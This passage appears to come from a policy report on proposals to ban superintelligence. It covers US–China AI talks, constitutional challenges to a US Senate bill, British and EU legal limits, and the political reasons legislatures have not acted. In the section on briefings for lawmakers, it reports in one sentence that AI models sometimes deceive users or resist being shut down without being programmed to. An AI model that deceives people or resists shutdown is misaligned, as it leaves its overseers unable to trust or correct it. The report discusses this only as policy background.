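The agreement's clause on force would let members sabotage or bomb a data centre to prevent superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The team cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat of such an attack might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against a nuclear power. An attack based on a mistaken report could also start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

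Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign such an agreement and suggest working toward it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. One early step would be a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China agreed to set up something close to that hotline in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

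The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name refers to AI in general. The two governments had agreed to use the term that way, and Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A treaty drafter would have to use the term carefully, because a ban on superintelligence in the leaders' sense would cover all AI, including spam filters.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The day after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve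 humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These announcements make it easier for each country to warn the other during an accident, and they weaken the claim that China will not discuss the subject. But none of them limits what either country may build or lets anyone inspect a data centre. During Xi's visit, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. Trust is still low. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

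Trump seems willing to deal with Xi but not to accept an international regulator. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The institute's agreement might suit him partly because it puts Washington and Beijing in charge instead of the UN. But the institute admits that the agreement would give up the American lead he wants to protect.

The G20 may not be much more receptive when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. On 1 and 2 September, all its members, including Britain and China, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. Those principles would be hard to reconcile with the treaty that Sobel's supporters hope for, because some body would have to carry out its inspections.

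## Constitutional limits and who has the power to legislate

No legislature has banned superintelligence, so no court has ruled on such a ban. If Congress passed S. 5493, AI companies would probably sue within weeks and ask a judge to suspend the law during the case. Their lawyers would have to argue from older cases about encryption software, repeat offenders, power stations, raisins and pork. The rulings in those cases are fairly clear, but we can mostly only predict how courts would apply them to AI.

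### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and American courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the program or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. The appeals court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

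The case is weak authority for the slogan "code is speech", though campaigners often cite it. As Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the appeal court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but that ruling binds only the four states the court covers. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeal court agreed but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

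Weights are further from speech than source code, because a programmer can read and discuss a page of code but nobody can read a trillion numbers. Rozenshtein therefore thinks that the First Amendment does not generally protect distributing weights. Mark and Scher (2025) agree in *Governing AI R&D*, though they expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised their work, calls it a starting point and not the final word. Other lawyers disagree, and an essay published by Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "a form of pure speech themselves".

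Companies have a stronger argument about what models produce. The Supreme Court has long protected people's right to receive ideas, and TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* applies that right to people who read a chatbot's answers. NetChoice, a trade group, treats every stage of AI development as a protected editorial judgment. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said a social network's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) counters that nobody at an AI company can specify or predict a model's outputs in any detail, which makes it hard to call them the company's own speech.

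Recent lawsuits have left the question open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's claim that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech. The parties later settled. In another Florida case, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and she is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In March 2026 a California judge refused to suspend a state law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, but he warned that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, LawAI reported.

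Even if a model is speech, the government can restrict it for a good enough reason. A law that depends on what the speech says must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more than it needs to. A law that applies regardless of the message needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. The pause in S. 5493 depends on training compute, not on what a model says. The bill's precursor on deceiving humans is legally riskier, because an official would have to judge the model's words.

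Congress's best precedent under the harder test is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher conclude that the government can rely on future harms. But they expect some judges to find loss of control too abstract a justification, and to accept the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons more easily.

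### What free speech would mean for a licence

Free-speech law could also decide who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, give access to a court and bear the burden of proof. If training counted as speech, a reactor-style licence that made the company prove its model safe could fail the last requirement. The licence would be much more likely to survive if the court found its rules content-neutral, because *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) exempted such rules from the *Freedman* requirements.

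Secrecy rules for research papers would face a harder test. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has had to show something close to direct, immediate and irreparable harm before it can stop a publication. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block an article in *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Neither S. 5493 nor the British draft is intended to ban publication, but a drafter should still say expressly that publishing a paper is not "development", so that a prosecutor can't argue that it is.

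### Whether "could lead to" is too vague

Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to make clear what it forbids and to limit the discretion of police and prosecutors. A challenge to S. 5493 on this ground would focus on its definition of a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

The closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law lengthened sentences for people with three earlier violent felonies. It named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court struck down that phrase. To apply it, judges had to imagine how somebody would ordinarily commit the earlier crime, guess how dangerous that would be, and decide how much danger was enough. The named crimes were little help because some were so much more dangerous than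 others. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) the Court struck down a similar phrase in deportation law by five votes to four.

A company would say S. 5493 has the same faults. A jury would have to imagine a machine that nobody has built and a route to it that experts dispute. The word "could" also sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-million chance might be enough. The six listed traits are as varied as the crimes in *Johnson*, because the ability to help design a nerve agent has no obvious connection to becoming more intelligent.

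The government could answer that the Court in *Johnson* objected to judging an imaginary crime. The Court said it was not casting doubt on the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a jury in an AI case would consider a real model and its test results. The government could also argue that the six traits are a complete list, so prosecutors would only have to prove that a model had one of them. The bill would be safer if its drafters wrote that a precursor "means" these six traits and dropped "could lead to".

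That would still leave vague phrases such as "greatly accelerate". Courts are more tolerant of loose wording if a business can ask an agency what it means, as the Supreme Court said in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a town that licensed shops selling drug pipes. Advance rulings from the new department would therefore make the statute easier to defend and to obey. If a judge still found the precursor rule too vague, the outright ban on superintelligence could survive without it, though the ban's reference to "most domains" would face a similar challenge.

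### How much Congress can leave to an agency

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar power, and the Court found the phrase too vague to authorise this. Two years later, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the federal courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

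These cases are a serious obstacle to a president who wants to license AI under existing statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the power to do it. S. 5493 is much safer in court, because the bill itself bans superintelligence and creates a department to regulate weaker systems. A judge could still reject the department's reading of details, such as a decision that "most domains" means 60 per cent of a list of occupations. Congress could largely solve this problem by adding a sentence that expressly gives the department the power to define such terms, which *Loper Bright* allows.

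Congress can't give away its lawmaking power entirely, and must give any agency it delegates to an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is currently easy to meet. In 2001 the Supreme Court accepted an instruction to set the air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". *Touby v. United States* (1991) is even more useful to a drafter who wants to let officials add precursors to superintelligence later. In that case the Court let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of illegal substances, even though people could go to prison for making them. Three justices argued for a stricter rule in a 2025 dissent, and AI companies would ask the rest of the Court to adopt it.

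Procedure may cause more trouble than legal doctrine. By Mark and Scher's figures, public comment and two White House reviews can delay a new rule by about eight months, on top of the time needed to write it. Congress can exempt the new department from these steps, and should if it wants the rules to keep up with advances in AI models.

### Whether the government must pay for a model it destroys

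The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed money to raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop under a programme to keep prices up. A company that had to surrender its weights for destruction would make the same argument about a far more expensive asset.

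The government's best answer is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had made landowners cut down their red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that was ruining nearby apple orchards. The Court held that the state did not owe the landowners the value of the trees. More recently, federal appeals courts have rejected claims for compensation from owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, after new rules outlawed the devices.

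The cedar argument suits a superintelligence better than the ordinary models that the precursor rule might also outlaw. A judge may doubt that a model millions of people use every day is a menace like a diseased tree. The sponsors' plan to let the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities would help here, because a company that can keep a modified model loses less.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, raises a smaller property question because it would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code and weights on request. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company's trade secrets were property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The department could avoid such a claim by keeping the code and weights confidential.

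### State laws that reach beyond the state

The constitutional rules on free speech and vague laws limit the states as well as Congress. States face a further limit because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate trade. Courts infer from this power that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the matter.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court interpreted this limit fairly narrowly. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. Since California imports nearly all its pork, farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The Court upheld the ban, which treated Californian and outside farmers alike. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice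 it controls business in other states.

By that reasoning, California could probably ban a Texas company from selling Californians access to a superintelligence. It is much less clear that the state could punish the company for building one in Texas, because *Ross* concerned sales inside California. xAI raised a similar objection to Colorado's AI law, saying it regulated development outside the state, according to HR Dive.

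### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can override state AI laws, and Republicans have been trying to get it to do so since 2025. The House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Later that year Congress left similar language out of the annual defence bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

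President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't override a state law, because only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation made under a federal statute can. Trump instead directed the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and other agencies to look for ways to override them. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money. By late June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

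In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's when the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacked that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Colorado was the Justice Department's first target. xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, the department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado agreed to pause enforcement. The court then blocked enforcement, which WLF counts as a win for the department. But Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

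Minnesota has kept its ban on AI tools that "nudify" photographs, which took effect in August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company, according to Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and did not address the merits of its free-speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The case shows that a state can ban a type of AI tool outright and enforce the ban while the challenge continues. Judges may be less willing to let a state enforce a ban on a machine that has not yet harmed anyone.

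Two members of the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have worked on narrower kinds of pre-emption. No version mentions a state ban on building superintelligence, so the last column of the table is a prediction based on the wording.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | Effect on a state ban on building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Rules aimed specifically at developing AI models, for three years | Overridden for three years |
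| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | New duties on developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Probably survives, since a ban is none of these |
| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | Rules less protective than the federal act | Survives if it counts as "more protective" |

A company might still argue that a state ban conflicted with the purpose of a federal act, for example if federal auditors had just examined the model and found no fault. The federal bill should specify whether states may prohibit what federal law only regulates. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September 2026, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

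### What a single state could still prohibit

As of December 2026, a state could probably make it a crime to build or run a superintelligence on its territory, or to sell its residents access to one. It could also refuse to buy such systems and bar its pension funds from investing in the companies building them. California's choice would matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

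The companies could respond by moving the work out of state. A laboratory that trained a superintelligence in Nevada and used it only for its own research there would break neither of California's rules. California also has no power over federal operations, so it could not stop the Department of Energy from training a model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, even though the laboratory is in the state. It also could not sign a treaty with China, because the Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

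### A British ban

If Parliament passed Sobel's bill, the British courts could not strike it down. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must, as far as possible, interpret legislation as compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. If they can't, the higher courts may declare it incompatible, but the act stays in force and Parliament decides whether to change it. A company that lost in Britain could then apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the UK in international law.

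Regulations have less protection than the act itself, because a court can quash them if a minister exceeds the powers the act gives. ControlAI's draft leaves its precursor skills and automated AI research to regulations, so companies would probably challenge those regulations first.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects property but lets governments restrict its use if they strike a fair balance between the owner and the public. After the Dunblane school shooting in 1996, the UK Parliament banned most handguns and paid people for the ones they surrendered. A gun dealer complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the scheme did not cover its lost business, and the court rejected the complaint in 2000. A ban on building superintelligence would probably survive a similar challenge.

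The draft's rule on destroying hardware is harder to defend because it has no exception for innocent owners. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Bulgaria for confiscating a lorry that the driver had used to smuggle drugs, because the company that owned it had no proper chance to argue its case. A firm that had rented chips to a guilty laboratory would be in much the same position.

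The convention's right to a fair trial includes the presumption of innocence. Section 22 of the draft may conflict with this because it makes employees who contributed to a company's offence prove their own innocence. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered a similar clause in terrorism law. Members of a banned group had to prove that they had joined before the ban and had done nothing for the group since. The judges decided that defendants only had to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution then had to disprove the claim. A court would probably interpret section 22 in the same way, since the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

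### The limits of EU power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. That power can support a ban. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, partly because member states had started to adopt different rules. But in 2000 it had annulled a law against tobacco advertising that covered even posters and ashtrays, because much of the law did nothing to help trade.

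An EU ban on selling superintelligence would resemble its ban on selling snus. A ban on building a superintelligence that nobody meant to sell would be harder to defend. The AI Act already excludes systems made solely for scientific research and those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so an EU ban could hardly cover a system that the French army built for itself.

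The EU also couldn't write prison sentences directly into such a law. It can require member states to make certain conduct a crime, but each national parliament then has to pass its own statute.

A member state that wanted to legislate first would have to get around the AI Act, whose preamble says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Germany, for instance, could defend its own ban as a national security measure, but a company that wanted to sell there would call it a trade barrier, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

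## Why few legislatures have acted

The obstacles to a ban on superintelligence are mostly political. The courts are not the main obstacle, since no bill has got far enough for anyone to challenge it. Campaigners, opponents and ministers explain the political obstacles differently, and some of their explanations fit the evidence much better than others.

### How rarely any bill becomes law

Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 of them, less than 2 per cent, became law. The share is somewhat higher counting bills whose text Congress copied into other laws. In Britain, 3 to 6 per cent of private members' bills usually become law.

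Suppose each of the three American bills that name superintelligence had a 2 per cent chance of passing, and Sobel's had a 4 per cent chance. If the four results were independent, the chance that all of them would fail is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.90, or 90 per cent.

So even if legislators had treated these bills like any others, probably none would have passed. The Sanders–Casar bill has also had only ten weeks to advance.

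Few legislators have tried to legislate on superintelligence, and both governments oppose the strictest proposals. Legislators are interested in AI more broadly. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 American states in 2025.

### Whether legislators know about the risk

In December 2025, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that most lawmakers still had not heard of superintelligence and its dangers (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). ControlAI campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in this claim. But the group has also briefed legislators one at a time and asked each to sign a statement, which is close to an experiment.

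*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings for UK politicians between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About a fifth of the meetings were with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many politicians were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

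*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that 125 politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, about 6 per cent of the members of the two Houses. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, about 48.5 per cent signed. ControlAI supplied the figures, and the analysts acknowledge that they belong to a volunteer group that works with it.

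Nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI signed its statement, a high rate for such an alarming message. Parliamentary staff had warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues, so the rate for the whole Parliament would be lower. The signatories called superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That could mean a licence or a reporting rule, so they did not endorse a ban by signing.

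Congress seems to have been no better informed. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who, in February 2025, met a House member unaware that people cannot simply read how a language model works. Two months later the same advocate met a congressional office director who wanted material explaining what a data centre is. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) records that ControlAI had briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. By lgonza's count, it had met only 18 members of Congress.

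Ignorance therefore helps to explain why almost nobody had proposed a law before 2025, but it explains much less about why the British government refuses to support one now. Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026. Two days later he told a committee of senior MPs that AI able to build itself without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point", but he did not propose a ban.

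Other campaigns show how far a list of supporters can go. The figures in this table are lgonza's, apart from the outcomes.

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for binding AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | No law |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| Zero Hour, for a stricter climate law | 246 | About 5.5 years | No law |
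| People's Pledge, for a vote on leaving the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Referendum in 2016, after other pressures too |

ControlAI recruited quickly for a group that started with no contacts in Parliament. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, won the support of 64 per cent of MPs, and about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. The government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI but has not persuaded a government to adopt its bill. If ControlAI's list of supporters keeps growing and ministers still refuse to legislate, lack of information will look like an even weaker explanation for their inaction.

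### Informed but unconvinced

Some people know the argument and reject it. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that large technology companies help fund, called the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that the benefits of AI are "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and that Congress would be giving up medical breakthroughs and lower costs because of predictions about what AI might become. He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

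Another objection is that superintelligence distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Axios noted that some critics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as hype for the industry, since it makes the companies' products sound immensely powerful. Breese cited damage to people's mental health and a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have escalated into warfare as examples of present harm.

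The objection about distraction is the weaker of the two. A legislature can pass more than one law, and a single regulator could deal with both kinds of harm. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and an oversight body with power over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Such a body could deal with a biased hiring tool and also regulate the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

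Castro's objection is more serious because the evidence for loss of control is limited. But it is a better argument for caution about a ban than for doing nothing. ITIF itself wants Congress to strengthen safety testing, which would make little sense if it thought the danger was negligible.

British ministers also say they take superintelligence seriously. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated Baroness Lloyd's assurance of this in December 2025, according to Hansard. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

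Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted text without permission risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime, and it can train lawfully by buying licences. The law is also hard to apply to models trained outside the UK. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

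Narayan's point about infrastructure is a reason to think that a ban would achieve little in Britain and would also cost British companies very little. Disbelief in the danger is presumably not the main obstacle, since ministers have mostly avoided defending their position by saying the danger is unreal.

### Money and access

Technology companies have far more contact with governments than their critics do. García Martínez cites figures showing that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than one for every two members of Congress. In Britain, lgonza used government disclosures to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The technology department met with industry almost nine times as often as with everyone else. Google and its AI laboratory had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups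 combined.

Most of those meetings were probably about investment, copyright or data centres, and a technology minister would meet technology companies anyway. Still, a minister who hears from Google more often than from all the outside groups combined will know more about what a ban would cost industry than about the arguments for it.

In the United States the industry also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in August 2025. A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Early in 2026 García Martínez estimated that two such groups could spend up to $200 million targeting politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development.

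They were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. Spending like that can influence many more politicians than it defeats, because others see what happened and keep quiet.

The threat was less effective in 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections and that groups favouring AI safety did well. Candidates who support regulation can now expect help as well as attacks. Some of the safety groups' money also came from the industry, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action in February.

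The results do not show that lobbying is harmless, because it happens mostly between elections and usually concerns the details of a bill. California and New York both removed outside audits from their frontier laws before the final versions took effect. The companies would have wanted this, although both governors gave their own reasons. There is much less evidence on the superintelligence bills. None has reached a final vote, so nobody can compare legislators' votes with the donations they received.

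The industry is also divided. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for more government oversight, which puts them at odds with Trump, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). None of the three has endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban. Industry pressure therefore better explains why the laws that have passed are weak than why some countries have no laws at all.

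### Rivalry between countries

American politicians often argue that China would win the race. Castro wrote that the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage". British ministers make a milder version of the argument. When peers asked for an international moratorium in January, the junior technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the UK must strategically embrace AI to protect itself from the harm that more advanced AI could do, MLex reported.

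Rivalry does not seem to be the main cause. Countries with no chance of winning the race would give up very little by passing a ban, so they should find it easier, but Canada, Australia and the EU member states have not passed one. Canada has no ban even though its Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence after ControlAI's campaign there.

Small countries might hold back even if they have no interest in winning the AI race, because their bans would have almost no direct effect. Like a British ban, a Canadian one would not stop work in California, so a Canadian politician would use up time and goodwill to achieve very little. The same reasoning applies to most of the world's legislatures, and it predicts what has happened fairly well. Smaller countries hold hearings and call for treaties but leave the first ban to somebody else.

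Rivalry with China probably gives members of Congress more reason to vote against a bill on superintelligence than to ignore the subject. Congress has often accepted costs to American technology companies when it saw a security benefit, as with export controls on chips. If a treaty with China became achievable and most members still opposed a ban, that would show that rivalry had not been their main objection.

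### Who is in power

Fortune reported that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans control the current Congress and Trump resists government oversight of AI. His advisers have opposed milder measures too. In December Axios reported that one of them, David Sacks, had called Amodei's plan for testing and waiting periods "regulatory capture".

House Republicans passed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, it would also have blocked a state ban on superintelligence, because it covered any law "regulating artificial intelligence models".

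But party loyalty explains only part of this. Almost every Republican senator voted to remove the moratorium, and Hawley, a Republican, wrote the first bill to name superintelligence. Democrats have been cautious as well. California and New York both had Democratic legislatures, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill and Governor Hochul had New York's weakened.

The British case is harder to explain by party politics. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and then won a very large majority. More than two years later, it has not introduced a bill to do so. In December 2025, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* urged the party to keep its promise and use the bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence.

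Holmes (2026), a Conservative peer who has proposed a broad AI bill, points out that successive governments since 2016 have decided that Britain needs no general AI law. Both main parties have governed in that time, and Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP parliamentarians all signed the September letter to Burnham. Opposition to a ban therefore comes from whichever party is in government rather than from one particular party.

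### Jobs, children and electricity bills

Legislators have limited time, and voters complain about problems they can already see. In the US midterm campaign, candidates from both parties talked about AI mainly in connection with job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Sanders also included workers' wages and power bills in his data-centre moratorium.

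Congress can act quickly on AI when identifiable people have been harmed, but superintelligence has no such victims who could testify for a ban. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed it without opposition in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

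A discussion of superintelligence can easily drift towards the economy, as one did in the House of Lords on 3 February. After Baroness Berger raised the subject, three of the seven follow-up questions were about government contracts for small AI firms, workers' job prospects, and how Britain could be among the economic winners. Viscount Colville then asked whether ministers might copy California's rule on publishing assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Hansard, Lord Leong replied by describing plans to teach AI skills to 10 million people and support small businesses.

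Concern about nearer problems can sometimes help the case for legislating on superintelligence. García Martínez found that the spread of sexualised deepfakes led some British parliamentarians to question whether the law could cope with AI at all, which made them more willing to hear about larger dangers. Smaller measures can also unite people who would not start with a ban. Sanders and Steve Bannon, for example, both opposed data centres.

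This explanation fits the record well so far, especially in the American states. It would look weaker if legislators passed laws on jobs and children in 2027 and still did not take up superintelligence in 2028.

### Testing and guidance in place of a statute

Governments also hold back because they think their existing tools are enough. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 that the government already legislates where it sees a need, and gave the Online Safety Act as an example.

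Burnham's speech of 30 November is the clearest example of this preference. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and ask the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact's principles include human control of AI, openness about risks, and independent checks on developers. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute. His budget set aside another £500 million for testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

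In the same announcement, the government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It plans its own amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the bill should also cover government services. The announcement did not mention the kill-switch amendment, which Sobel and 11 co-sponsors had tabled in March.

Ministers have good reasons to prefer such methods. The AI Security Institute can change a test in a week, whereas an act might take a year to pass and then go out of date. Companies cooperate with the institute partly because it cannot punish them, and a law could make them more guarded. Ministers also avoid having to define superintelligence, as they would in a statute.

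The weakness is that a company can stop cooperating whenever cooperation becomes expensive. Baroness Berger told the Lords that leading AI companies had repeatedly failed to keep their safety pledges. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned at a meeting Holmes held in Parliament that a wait-and-see approach inevitably turns into dealing with problems one by one as they appear.

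In Washington, the executive branch needs voluntary help less. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in June by sending a letter. A president with that power has little reason to ask Congress for a law specifying when he may use it and letting companies appeal.

This account best explains the British government's position. It predicts that a government will express alarm, pay for tests and seek an international agreement while refusing to create a criminal offence, and Burnham has done all of these. The account would look wrong if a company refused to let the institute test a dangerous model and ministers still declined to legislate, because their preferred method would then have failed.

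### What the polls asked

Few legislatures have acted even though the public is worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

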